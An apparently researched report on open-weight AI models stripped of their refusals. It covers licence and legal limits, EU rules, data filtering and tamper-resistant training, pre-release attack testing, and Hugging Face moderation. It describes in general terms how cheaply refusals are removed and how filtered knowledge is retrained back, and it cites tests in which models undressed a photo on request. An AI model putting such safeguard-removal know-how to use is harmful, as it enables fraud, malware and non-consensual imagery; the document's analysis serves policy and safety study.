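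Copyright requires a human author. The US Copyright Office asks whether a person had "creative control" over a work and actually formed its expressive elements. A developer chooses the training data and the method, but an automated process sets each of the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. American law also denies copyright to procedures and methods of operation, which is roughly what weights are. Lemley and Henderson conclude that copyright probably does not protect weights in most cases, and cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about protection under Canadian and EU law.

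A developer's best argument that copyright protects model weights compares them to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer runs. Courts treat verbatim copying of object code as infringement even though people can't read it, and downloading a model also copies it verbatim. Lemley and Henderson answer that object code is a translation of something programmers wrote by hand, while nobody wrote the weights. That seems right about the individual numbers, but a judge might give developers more credit than Lemley and Henderson do for the deliberate work of post-training.

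Open licences depend on whether the weights are protected by copyright. These licences let people copy a work on certain conditions, and anyone who breaks the conditions loses permission, so further copying infringes the copyright. An American appeals court accepted this reasoning for ordinary open-source software in 2008, in *Jacobsen v. Katzer*. If nobody owns a copyright in the weights, people don't need permission to copy them, so losing it wouldn't make further copying an infringement.

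The remaining legal basis is contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. Suppose Ana accepts Google's terms, downloads a Gemma model, removes its refusals, and posts the result labeled as MIT-licensed. Ben then downloads Ana's version. Google may have a claim against Ana, but Ben never agreed to Google's terms, even if they are written to cover copies from other sources. Courts have occasionally enforced terms against later recipients of a piece of software, but they are reluctant to do so, and Lemley and Henderson doubt that there is any property here for the terms to attach to.

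Even the claim against Ana could fail. The US Copyright Act overrides state-law claims, including contract claims, that are equivalent to copyright claims. Courts disagree about which contract claims this covers. In 1996 one appeals court enforced a contract that barred commercial use of a database. In 2022 another refused to let Genius, a song-lyrics site, enforce its terms against Google for copying lyrics that Genius didn't own. The first court would probably enforce a non-commercial or research-only condition, but the second might not.

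Bans on harmful uses are more likely to hold up in court than research-only conditions. A clause against impersonating people or writing malware protects privacy or public safety, which copyright doesn't cover, so a court has less reason to treat it as a copyright restriction. A ban on removing refusals is harder to classify. Its purpose is safety, but it restricts how people modify a file, and control over modified versions is one of the main rights that copyright grants.

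Two other American statutes probably give the developer little help. The Digital Millennium Copyright Act forbids people to bypass technical locks on copyrighted works, but the Copyright Office has taken the position that getting round a model's guardrails, including by fine-tuning, is not circumvention under the Act. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act forbids people to break into computers, but the Supreme Court held in 2021 that people with lawful access to a computer don't commit the offence merely by using that access in a forbidden way. A developer that publishes its weights has given everyone the whole file, so Lemley and Henderson think it would be a stretch to call the removal of refusals hacking.

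These arguments come from two academics, not a court. In their 2025 article, they wrote that no model developer had sought damages or a court order over its terms, though some had suspended accounts. McDuff and colleagues, who favour behavioural-use clauses, acknowledged the same year that these had not been "standardized or tested in court".

Developers have reasons to avoid testing their terms in court. Many trained their models on text from websites whose terms forbade it, so they would make unsympathetic plaintiffs, and a ruling in their favour might help the websites sue them. A defeat would confirm that the terms are weak. Developers would also struggle to calculate how much money they lost when somebody removed a model's refusals and gave it away.

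A dispute over a data licence may indicate how a court would read the word "research". Proskauer's *Data License Restrictions in the AI Spotlight* (2025) describes a federal lawsuit between Fastcase, which supplies legal data, and Alexi Technologies, which used the data for AI. The outcome may depend on the meaning of broad terms such as "internal research" and "training". In December 2025 the court refused Alexi's emergency request for updated data because the harm Alexi predicted was too speculative, but it did not decide what the terms meant. If two companies with lawyers can disagree about what "research" means in their own licence, a one-line statement on a download page will be no easier to interpret.

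### Does a disclaimer protect the publisher?

A disclaimer can't take away the rights of a fraud victim who never agreed to it. It might help the publisher indirectly, by supporting an argument that they took reasonable care, but a warning on a model with its refusals removed is weak evidence of care, and a court would presumably ask what else the publisher did.

In a criminal case, the prosecution's main difficulty is proving the publisher's state of mind. Under American law, a person who helps commit a crime is generally guilty only if they meant to help bring it about. Someone who posts a file publicly usually knows that a few downloaders will misuse it, but not who they are or what they plan.

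A legitimate label has not always protected sellers of ordinary software from prosecution. Taylor Huddleston, a programmer in Arkansas, presented NanoCore, a program for controlling computers remotely, as a tool for legitimate users, but he also sold it on a forum popular with hackers. He pleaded guilty in 2017 to aiding and abetting computer intrusions and received 33 months in prison.

Colton Grubbs of Kentucky described LuminosityLink, a similar program, as a tool for system administrators. But its advertised features included hiding from anti-malware software, and Grubbs admitted knowing that some customers used it on other people's computers without permission. He was sentenced to 30 months in prison in 2018.

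Operators of attack-for-hire services, known as booters, often call them "stressers" and say that customers use them to test their own sites. Matthew Gatrel of Illinois, who ran two such services, went to trial in 2021. Prosecutors had evidence that he advised customers on how to take down particular kinds of target. The jury convicted him, and he was sentenced to two years in prison.

Huddleston and Grubbs pleaded guilty, so no judge had to decide how much legal force their labels had. In all three cases, though, the prosecution had evidence of what the seller did as well as what the product could do. The sellers' customers, advertising and support messages mattered more than their labels.

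Many people who publish stripped models leave far less evidence of this kind, because they give the model away, don't know who downloads it and never discuss a target with anyone. Suppose one publisher posts a stripped model with test results and an explanation of how refusals work, while another advertises the same model as good for ransomware and helps a buyer get it running. Both label it "for research only". That label is consistent with everything else the first publisher did, but it looks like a pretence beside the second publisher's advertisement.

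A disclaimer can also count against the person who wrote it. A detailed warning, such as "I am not responsible if you use this to build weapons", makes it harder for the publisher to claim later that they didn't foresee that use. This isn't a reason to leave warnings out, since foreseeing misuse is different from wanting it.

### Does either one change the user's crime?

A person who uses a stripped model to defraud a pensioner commits fraud, as they would with any other tool, whether the licence allowed every use or only research. Lemley and Henderson likewise argue that if someone uses a model's output to break into another computer, the crime is the break-in, not the use of the model.

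Breaking a research-only condition isn't generally a crime in itself. It may be a breach of contract, if there was a contract, but that is a matter between the user and the licensor. The condition might still help a prosecutor, because a user who clicked to accept terms forbidding malware can't easily claim they thought the model's publisher approved of it.

Whether a user is guilty can depend on whether they were doing real research. In Britain, for example, it is an offence to collect information likely to be useful to a terrorist, but the law recognises academic research as a reasonable excuse. The excuse depends on why the person had the material, so a historian can rely on it even if the model came without a research-only label, and adding that label to the model card doesn't excuse someone who is planning an attack.

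### The EU's threshold for people who modify models

Regulators could avoid these problems of intent and contract by placing duties directly on anyone who publishes a model. The EU's AI Act does this for providers of general-purpose AI models, which can do a wide range of tasks. But guidelines from the European Commission (2025) leave out nearly everyone who modifies someone else's model.

The Act defines a provider as a person or organisation that develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, whether for payment or free. "Placing on the market" means supplying it in the course of commercial activity. A hobbyist who posts a model with its refusals removed may therefore fall outside the definition.

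Under the guidelines, even someone who acts commercially counts as a new provider only if their modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the Act's term for large-scale risk from the most capable models). The Commission's indicative threshold for such a change is that the modification used more than a third of the computation that went into training the original model.

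Computation here means the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The European Commission notes that it is typically proportional to the number of parameters multiplied by the amount of training data. A modified model usually has as many parameters as the original, so the parameters cancel out:

modification compute ÷ original compute ≈ new training data ÷ original training data

Training a model with about 110 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens (word fragments) takes about 10²⁵ operations, by the common rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token. To reach the threshold, a modifier would have to train it on another 5 trillion tokens. Somebody who removed its refusals by training it on 10 million tokens would fall short by a factor of 500,000.

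The cost of removal leads to a similar conclusion. Vonk's figure for GLM-5.3 was about $1,200, which would buy 1.2 × 10²¹ operations if a dollar of rented computing buys roughly 10¹⁸.

| Computation | Operations | Compared with the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Training the example model | 10²⁵ | 3 times as much |
| The threshold, a third of that | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | Equal |
| What $1,200 might buy | 1.2 × 10²¹ | About 2,800 times too little |
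| Further training on 10 million tokens | 6.7 × 10¹⁸ | About 500,000 times too little |

The 10 million tokens and the price of computing are assumptions, but either could be wrong by a factor of a hundred without changing the result. Modifiers often can't find out how much computation the original model took. In that case the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for others. The computation bought with the $1,200 would fall short of even the lower threshold by a factor of nearly 30.

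Computation is a poor measure of changes to a model's refusals, though it is a reasonable measure of how much the model has learned. A company that spends heavily on teaching a model Finnish law could become a provider, while a person who spends the price of a laptop to make the same model willing to help with malware does not. The guidelines' broader test mentions systemic risk, so the European Commission could argue that a very capable model with its refusals removed meets it. The Commission's *General FAQ* points the other way, since it ties provider status specifically to the one-third figure. It also notes that the guidelines aren't binding and that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

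The guidelines' reasoning puts the responsibility on the original developer instead. The guidelines treat a large modification as a new model partly because the original provider couldn't reasonably have foreseen the change in systemic risk. Refusal removal is easy to foresee, and OpenAI predicted it in its model card. Providers of models with systemic risk, including open-weight ones, must assess and reduce that risk throughout the model's life. They would struggle to do this properly if they assumed that the refusals would stay in place.

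Even a modifier who crossed the threshold would mostly face paperwork. For an ordinary model, they would have to document the change, summarise the new training data and have a copyright policy. For a model with systemic risk, they would also have to notify the Commission, test and secure the model, and report serious incidents. These duties would make it hard to casually publish a frontier model with its refusals removed, but they wouldn't ban it.

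A research-only condition can give an original developer more duties under the Act. Providers of free and open-source models don't have to write technical documentation for regulators, unless the model has systemic risk. Under the guidelines, a licence that limits use to research doesn't qualify for this exemption. The guidelines do allow narrow safety terms that are proportionate to a serious risk, and checks on users' identity. A carefully written ban on dangerous uses might therefore keep the exemption.

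The Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models since August 2026. Its AI Office has so far relied mainly on technical discussions with companies, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission clarifies obligations for general-purpose AI models under AI Act*. The office can't hold such discussions with someone who publishes a model from an anonymous account.

### Laws about what a tool is for

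Legislators who can't easily regulate the removal of refusals can instead ban tools that cause a particular harm. The EU did so in July 2026, when it amended the AI Act to prohibit certain AI systems that produce sexual images of identifiable people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. The ban covers video and audio as well as images, and has applied since 2 December 2026.

*The 2026 revision of the AI Act* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) describes two ways a provider can break the ban. The provider can offer a system intended to make such material, or one that lacks adequate safeguards and makes it as a foreseeable and reproducible result, without significant technical modification. A person who uses a system in a professional capacity breaks the ban only by using it for the purpose of making the material.

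A disclaimer has some bearing on intended purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) notes that intended purpose under the Act depends on the provider's instructions, advertising, statements and technical documentation. "Not for images of real people" is one such statement. It would be weak evidence on a site that advertises a button for undressing people in photographs, but it could help show that the provider of a general image generator intended other uses.

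The second route makes that defence much less useful. Suppose somebody removes the safeguards from an image model, puts it in an app and labels it "research only". If the app readily produces nude pictures of real people, that result is foreseeable whatever the app is meant for. The provider would then have to show reasonable technical measures that reliably prevent it, and a disclaimer does not count as one.

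The phrase "without requiring significant technical modification" could cause trouble for developers who publish image models with working safeguards. If removing the safeguards counts as a significant modification, the legal risk falls on the person who removes them rather than on the original developer. But the faster and easier a tool makes removal, the more a court might doubt that the modification is significant, which would weaken the developer's position.

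The ban also applies to AI systems, and a file of weights may count only as a model until somebody builds it into an application. This makes the ban easier to enforce against the application's operator than against the person who posted the file. The ban covers images, video and audio, so it doesn't apply to a stripped language model that writes phishing emails. The Act's rules for users don't cover personal, non-professional activity, so making such pictures privately at home is a matter for ordinary criminal law.

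The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies it is whichever is lower, as Jarovsky (2026) points out in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*. A start-up with a turnover of €1 million would therefore pay at most €70,000. That would still hurt a legitimate business, but a profitable nudification site might treat it as a business expense.

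Member states may allow a defence to the ban on child sexual abuse material for conduct with a medical, scientific or similar purpose, according to Radel-Cormann. The defence has to exist in national law, and the person relying on it would need to show a real purpose of that kind, so a research-only label is not enough.

Britain chose criminal law over fines in the Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025. The bill contained an offence of making, possessing or distributing AI tools designed to generate child sexual abuse material, with up to five years in prison. The offence covers individuals who adapt a model as well as companies that sell one, and no victim has to come forward first. In November 2025 the government proposed letting authorised testers check whether models can produce such material. Under that approach, researchers are protected by getting permission in advance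 rather than by describing their own work as research.

The effect of a law depends heavily on whom it covers, as American examples show. California's AI Transparency Act requires large AI providers, those with more than a million monthly users, to license their systems on terms that preserve the marks identifying AI-generated content. The act therefore has little to do with refusals, and a volunteer who publishes a model with its refusals removed is not a large provider. In 2024 an American federal agency raised the possibility of government approval for model licences before developers release weights. Lemley and Henderson advise policymakers to be wary of relying on licence terms before a court has tested them.

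In August 2024, San Francisco's city attorney used a much older kind of law, California's unfair competition statute, to sue the operators of nudification websites. The complaint in *People v. Sol Ecom* described how people had modified open-source image models to nudify images. The city could base its case on a business and what it sold, so it did not need a rule about weights, licences or refusals.

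Lemley and Henderson would prefer statutes to private licences as a way of separating good uses of AI from bad ones. The distinction is easiest to draw for a tool with one obvious use, such as a nudification app. A language model with its refusals removed can help someone write malware, but it can also help them analyse malware or write a crime novel. Applying a law against tools made for crime would first require showing which of these uses the model was made for.

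## Which safeguards can survive inside the model?

Removing refusals changes how a model responds but leaves in place any safeguard that limits what the model knows or can do. The best-tested of these is data filtering, in which the developer leaves dangerous material out of the training data. Filtering works much better against some dangers than others.

### Why missing knowledge can outlast refusals

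Developers add refusals late, when the model already has most of its knowledge. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, describes the view that safety training often acts as a "wrapper", suppressing abilities without removing them. Consistent with this, Jain and colleagues found in 2023 that fine-tuning rarely changes a model's underlying capabilities, and that a little further training on a related task can revive a suppressed capability.

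A model with its refusals removed can still only guess at an answer it never learned, because the missing knowledge has to come from outside the model file. Undoing a refusal requires only what is already in the file.

### Deep Ignorance

In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues tested data filtering by training language models from scratch, some on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove certain biology content. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters and trained on about 550 billion tokens. Software searched every document for terms associated with biological threats and kept the roughly 91% that had few or none. In the strict version, the team discarded the rest. In a milder version, a second program reviewed the flagged documents during the last phase of training and restored the harmless ones. The milder filter increased training computation by less than 1%.

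The team then measured what the models knew about subjects close to biological weapons, using a public set of multiple-choice questions that are not themselves dangerous. Always picking the longest of the four answers would have scored 46%, so the researchers first dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. In a harder format, where the models couldn't compare the options, the filtered models did no better than chance. The researchers saw no loss in unrelated abilities such as general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension.

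The researchers then tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of retraining (rounds of adjustments to the weights) on 305 million tokens, more than ten times as much as the best post-training safeguards could withstand. Harmless retraining on encyclopaedia articles didn't restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid the leading post-training safeguard. This matters because companies often adapt open-weight models to their own documents.

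The main weakness of filtering is that a model can still use information that someone gives it. O'Brien's team had another AI model write 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers, then tested the filtered models with and without the relevant abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. A filtered model connected to a search engine could therefore use facts it never learned in training.

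Circuit breaking, a form of post-training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, stopped models from using the abstracts. Combining it with filtering gave the best protection overall, but none of the defences withstood retraining together with supplied text.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for dangerous information doesn't need a model to find it. That argument is stronger for a single fact than for a set of technical papers, because a novice may not be able to follow the papers or notice where they disagree. A capable model could help with both.

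The experiment has other limits. The models were weaker than other open-weight models of their size and were not trained as chat assistants, and multiple-choice questions measure book knowledge rather than laboratory skill. The team also added deliberately false biology to the training data, hoping to make the filtered models' ignorance harder to reverse, but found no convincing benefit. The false documents often raised these models' scores.

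### The price of putting knowledge back

Reversing a filter doesn't take much computing power. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) estimate that one of the longest *Deep Ignorance* retraining runs would cost about $50. They interpret the *Deep Ignorance* result less favourably than O'Brien's team does, taking it to show that up to 10,000 steps of retraining is enough to recover the lost performance. The retraining used only about one token for every 1,800 in the original training.

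O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps is not very many, but they expect attackers to be limited more by a lack of good data. Their retraining used a research collection of 24,453 documents, which cost more than $200,000 to produce together with its accompanying tests. Truly dangerous material might be even harder to assemble, because selecting and checking it would take expertise. If an attacker had to spend even $20,000 on data, that would be 400 times the cost of the computing.

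Maiwald and colleagues tested data filtering in a case where the removed data are easy to get. Protein language models learn patterns in protein sequences much as chatbots learn patterns in words, and biologists use them to predict the effects of mutations. The team trained models of 8 million to 3 billion parameters without viral proteins. Filtering made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins, with greater losses in larger models, and barely affected other tasks. But retraining on the missing sequences restored the lost performance at every size, for at most about $80.

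So the harder the missing data are to obtain, the better a filter generally protects a model. Filtering works poorly for protein sequences, since scientists share them openly. It should work better for practical know-how that few people have written down.

Even an expensive repair has to be done only once, since others could copy the result as easily as they copy stripped models. But the people who make stripped models today mostly work with what is already in the model file. To make the repair, they would need both the data and a reason to add it.

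Partial filtering may achieve very little. OpenAI cut several biology datasets by about half when it trained gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed OpenAI model whose biology data had not been cut in this way. After both models were trained not to refuse, they scored about the same on biology. This is not surprising if most facts appear in many documents, because the remaining half will still contain them. The comparison did not test OpenAI's separate filter for hazardous material.

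It is also unclear how well filtering will work in much larger models. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which removes individual words and fragments instead of whole documents, found that filtering became more effective as models grew. But it warns that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from the few examples the filter misses or from examples in a user's prompt. The paper advises against using filtering as the only safeguard.

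### Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot AI tried to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability by filtering its training data. It announced the model in October 2026 and published the weights in November. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model got better at exploiting software flaws as its training expanded, though nobody had set out to teach it this. Moonshot traced the skill to security material in the general text used midway through training and to security tasks in reinforcement learning, where a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. The company removed the security material from both and kept the general programming material.

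Moonshot said it wanted to avoid publishing weights that "would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", as quoted in ChinaTechNews' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It measured the effect on an in-house test that asks a model to write working exploits for recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the core of the Linux operating system. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives the scores.

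| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But they prevented only a small part of the improvement over Kimi K3:

share of the gain prevented = (90.5 − 81.0) ÷ (90.5 − 33.3) ≈ 17%

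The other 83% of the gain remained after Moonshot removed the security data. The public benefits even less if attackers can download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher than the filtered Kimi.

Moonshot AI also applied this filter late. Its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as Kimi K3 with much more post-training, so the model had already learned whatever security material was in K3's original training data. Filtering from the start might have achieved more. Moonshot's comparison also doesn't measure how easily someone could train the lost skill back in.

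An outside test confirms that the released model is still good at attacking computer networks. UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well on three new simulated networks, though neither completed the hardest one. No open-weight model had performed that well before.

Moonshot can fairly reply that it kept its word. It had promised only to stay behind the best closed models, and Claude Mythos 5 came out in June, about five months before the Kimi weights. Maier reports Moonshot's argument that defenders also need capable models, for instance to check old code that rarely gets a security review. But a limit set relative to closed models rises whenever they improve, so under the same rule Moonshot could publish a far more dangerous model next year.

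### Facts are easier to leave out than skills

Filtering worked much better in *Deep Ignorance* than in Kimi K3.1 Pro, probably partly because the subject matter differed. The two tests also differ in size, method and timing, so the results don't isolate a cause.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that filtering suits precise knowledge, which a model learns from a small share of its training documents. If only a few hundred papers describe a laboratory technique, a developer can leave them out and lose little else. Hacking is harder to filter out because it uses many of the same skills as ordinary programming. Repairing a memory error and exploiting it both require understanding the error, and a developer can't remove that understanding without making the model worse at programming.

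When OpenAI's gpt-oss failed hacking tests, Wallace and colleagues found that most of the failures had little to do with security. The model managed its time badly, misused its tools and gave up too soon on promising approaches. Training that corrects those faults would make it better at hacking and at almost everything else. The training material need not mention attacks, so a filter that looks for security topics would miss it.

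The protein models show that filtering is imperfect in biology too. The largest unfiltered models were much better than the smallest at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. Over the same range of sizes, models trained without viral proteins improved 36% as much, presumably by applying what they had learned from other proteins. Larger models may be able to work out more from the data that filtering leaves in.

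Filtering training data is also a poor way to control what a model is willing to do. In two earlier studies, researchers removed toxic and other harmful text from the training data, then gave the models ordinary safety training. These models were sometimes easier to trick than unfiltered ones. The researchers suspected that a model needs some exposure to harmful content to learn to avoid it. O'Brien's team thinks this is true of tendencies such as rudeness or compliance but not of scientific facts. That is still a hypothesis, based on fairly small models.

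For much everyday crime, there is nothing obvious to filter. Writing a phishing email requires the ability to write fluently and persuasively and some knowledge of how banks write to their customers, and any useful writing assistant will have both.

Maiwald and colleagues describe an alternative for knowledge that has both good and bad uses. During training, a developer steers the dangerous knowledge into a small set of parameters, then deletes those parameters from the version released to the public. Vetted users can receive the full model from the same training run.

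### Training a model to resist changes

Tamper-resistant training is meant to make a safeguard survive deliberate attempts to remove it. In a method called TAR, developers simulate tampering during training and adjust the weights so that the safeguard persists. Ideally, anyone who tried to remove the safeguard from the published model would either fail or damage the model too badly for it to be useful.

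Early results looked good. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024) introduced a method called TAR and applied it to both refusals and weapons knowledge. It reported that TAR was the first method to withstand the paper's own demanding tests, and concluded that progress on tamper resistance was "tractable".

O'Brien and colleagues decided against using TAR as a comparison, partly because two other independent teams had found that it resisted retraining poorly. Those teams also found that it made models less fluent and worse at unrelated tasks. A developer might accept that loss of quality only if the safeguard lasted.

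Other defences have the same problem as TAR. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) cites a review which found that papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or even tens of thousands of steps. When other researchers test these defences, the best hold out for only several hundred. This gap can arise without dishonesty, because each team chose its own attacks and measure of success, and a defence usually does well against the attacks its designers had in mind.

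*TamperBench*, by Hossain and colleagues, tested 21 open-weight models against the same nine kinds of tampering. Five were versions of Meta's Llama 3 with added defences, including a TAR model whose weights the method's inventors had published. For each model, the team looked for the version of each attack that did the most harm while lowering the model's score on a knowledge exam by no more than 10%.

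Every model's refusals failed under at least one kind of tampering. The researchers scored answers from 0 to 1 for how compliant, specific and convincing they were, and all 21 models scored above 0.74 after the most effective attack. The scores are a clear enough test of whether refusals survive, though they measure real danger less well.

### Can tamper resistance be made durable?

Researchers disagree about whether these failures come from immature methods or a deeper problem. The TAR paper treats tamper resistance as an engineering problem that further work can solve. O'Brien's team thinks post-training is the wrong place to start, because it rarely changes a model's knowledge deeply enough to prevent that knowledge from being recovered. Maiwald's team calls safeguarding open-weight models "an unsolved problem" and concludes that even filtering is not durable against someone who has the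 relevant data.

They differ partly over what to count. Running ten thousand steps costs about $50, so a defence that withstands that many is weaker than it sounds. O'Brien and colleagues observe that anyone equipped to run 100 steps could almost certainly run thousands. Step counts are useful for comparing defences in a laboratory, but a developer deciding whether to publish needs to know how much money, skill and data an attack would require.

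By that standard, the outlook is worse for refusals than for knowledge filtering. An attacker needs expert material that may be hard to get to restore filtered knowledge, but removing refusals only requires changing the behaviour of a model that already knows the answers. No published result rules out a future method that would make removing refusals destroy the model's abilities, but as of 2026 no such method has proved as strong in independent tests as its inventors reported.

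A defence that only slows attackers down might still have some value. Many people who strip refusals from models rely on an automated tool. If it failed on a model, most of them probably couldn't remove the model's refusals until somebody improved the tool. That could take anywhere from an afternoon to months, so developers would be unwise to count on the delay.

### Testing the model that an attacker would have

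A developer that can't make its safeguards permanent can at least test what the model does without them, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues tried to make the altered model as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed a technically skilled attacker who had more than a million dollars' worth of computing but couldn't build such a model from scratch.

One result shows why testing a retrained model is better than testing only the released version. On a set of questions about planning a biological attack, the released model scored zero because it always refused, as OpenAI intended. After retraining, it beat the experts' approximate score of 20%, which showed what anyone with the weights and enough skill could get the model to do.

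In biology more generally, the altered model did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on all but one of OpenAI's own tests, and it beat o3 on that one by a single point. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold for risk. The altered model also did much worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. It matched or slightly outperformed other open-weight models, and SecureBio, an outside biosecurity group, found that it scored three to five points higher than China's DeepSeek R1.

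Retraining made little difference to hacking performance. The original model had never refused the hacking tests, so removing its refusals gave it no advantage. None of the models, including o3, could take over a simulated network without hints. The researchers estimated that an attacker would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. That many attempts would be practical mainly where failures go unnoticed.

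The study probably understates what an attacker could do. The researchers did not put back the hazardous documents that OpenAI had filtered out, and they acknowledge that doing so might have helped the model. They used fairly simple tools and a limited set of training examples. But they didn't retrain the rival open-weight models, so gpt-oss may look more dangerous by comparison than it was. They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capabilities already available but would not advance them significantly.

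### Making the test a condition of release

OpenAI argued for this sort of test as a general principle, saying that a rigorous assessment of an open-weight release should cover a reasonable range of ways a malicious person could feasibly modify the model. Tech Against Terrorism's proposal would also require developers to publish the results.

A binding rule would require the developer, before publishing the weights, to remove the refusals, retrain the model in the most dangerous subjects and compare the results with a limit fixed in advance. If the model exceeded the limit, the developer would have to either filter the data and train again or keep the model closed. The case for such a rule is that the developer has no choice left once the weights are published. The rule would also stop developers from presenting a high refusal rate as evidence that a model is safe to publish.

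The limit could be relative or absolute, and both have drawbacks. A relative limit restricts how much a model adds to what people can already download. Wallace and colleagues warn that a series of releases could each stay within such a limit and still reach a dangerous level together. If every new model may beat the best existing one by three points, ten releases can add 30 points. An absolute limit prevents this, but it could also block a model no more dangerous than one people can already download, which would deprive honest users of it and barely inconvenience attackers. OpenAI considered both the relative and absolute levels, and a rule could include both.

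A small developer, such as a university group, can't spend a million dollars attacking its own model. But removing refusals is cheap, about $1,200 even for GLM-5.3, so a rule could require every developer to test its model against that attack and reserve the full test for the most capable models.

A developer that has already paid for a model has an interest in concluding that it is safe. OpenAI's own advisory group, for example, reviewed the company's test. Government testers would be more independent, but they would have to test versions with the refusals removed as well as the ones developers release.

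Passing the test would show only that the testers' methods had failed to make the model dangerous. Attackers may have better methods a year later, while the weights stay the same. A cautious limit would therefore be well below the level that causes real concern. OpenAI's researchers think even small open-weight models may eventually reach the "High" threshold if progress continues.

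## What barriers remain outside the model?

A person who wants to misuse a model whose refusals have been removed has to find a copy, run it or pay a company to run it, and then use its answers to cause harm. Other people, most of whom never see the publisher's disclaimer, can get in the way at each step. They include a hosting platform's moderators, the company that runs the model, a software maker that fixes a flaw, a bank and the police.

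### What Hugging Face forbids

Hugging Face is the main place where people publish models with their refusals removed, so its content policy is usually the first barrier a misuser faces. *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*, from ConductAtlas' archive of companies' terms, reproduces the policy's clauses on hacking, which forbid content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to transmit or generate malicious code.

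A lot depends on the word "designed". A model without refusals will write malware on request, but it will also do ordinary tasks such as writing a cover letter, and Stokel-Walker points out that removing the safeguards doesn't necessarily mean the model was built for attacks. The developer of the tool that automates refusal removal made the same argument, saying that it turns a model into "an answering machine". Moderators can't see what a publisher intended, so they must judge by the model's name, its description and any record of further training. Extra training on exploits would be better evidence that a model was designed for attacks than missing refusals would be.

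GitHub's rules are more explicit about context. GitHub allows dual-use security material, assumes that people post it with good intentions, and restricts it only in rare cases of very widespread abuse, to disrupt an attack in progress. Under a separate rule for AI tools, GitHub bans projects that promote making child sexual abuse material, violent extremist propaganda or intimate images of people without their consent. Its moderators consider how a project is configured and marketed.

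On both platforms, then, whether a model stays up can depend on how its publisher describes it. This gives the publisher a reason to tone down the description, which doesn't make the model any less dangerous.

Another clause in Hugging Face's policy seems to fit models without refusals better. According to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, users must take "appropriate steps to minimise the risk" that anything they upload could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. Removing a model's refusals increases that risk, whatever the publisher intends. But ConductAtlas lists this as a duty for Australian users, so it may not apply to anyone else.

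Moderators have milder options than removal. According to Hugging Face's documentation, when users flag a model as high risk, the company considers showing it less prominently, asking the publisher to make it private, putting it behind an access gate or disabling it. Much of this moderation starts with a report. In one case, a Hugging Face employee (no-mad, in *Illegal or restricted content*) flagged an app after a private complaint, told its owners to add guardrails or remove the offending material, and offered to reinstate it afterwards. That approach suits a careless developer but not the publisher of a stripped model, who left out the guardrails on purpose.

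eSafety, Australia's online-safety regulator, notes in *Hugging Face* that the platform also works with a security company that scans models for malicious code. The scan protects users from viruses hidden in the files they download, but it does not test what the model will write.

The "not for all audiences" label only warns visitors about sensitive content, so it does even less against misuse. In the census by Lin and colleagues, 16.5% of the uncensored models carried it. The others weren't necessarily breaking a rule, since the census included many base models with nothing adult on their pages. But anyone using the label to find or filter uncensored models would miss about five out of six.

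The chipmaker Nvidia has since moved to buy Hugging Face. The written policy was unchanged, and still dated 10 April 2025, when ConductAtlas last captured it on 21 October 2026, after the deal was announced. That was early for a new owner to have rewritten it, and Nvidia could make enforcement stricter or laxer without changing the text.

### Undressing tools that run in a browser

Hugging Face also offers Spaces, small apps that run a model in the visitor's browser window. For many of them, Hugging Face supplies the computers as well as the web page, so it has more control over a Space than over a file that somebody downloads and runs at home.

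Bouchaud and Semenzin examined these apps in *Unmoderated by Design* (2026), a report for the European non-profit AI Forensics. On 25 June 2026 they collected the most-liked Spaces for 14 kinds of task, up to 100 for each, and had an AI model read the source code of those that produced images or video. Only 3% checked their output for explicit content, and none checked the user's prompt or uploaded picture.

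The researchers then asked each of the models behind nine leading image-editing Spaces to undress a woman in an AI-generated photograph. Seven did so after one plain request, with no jailbreak. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini refuse this kind of request, according to *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds* (Stan, 2026). The test doesn't establish that anyone had removed safeguards from the seven models, and some image models never had any.

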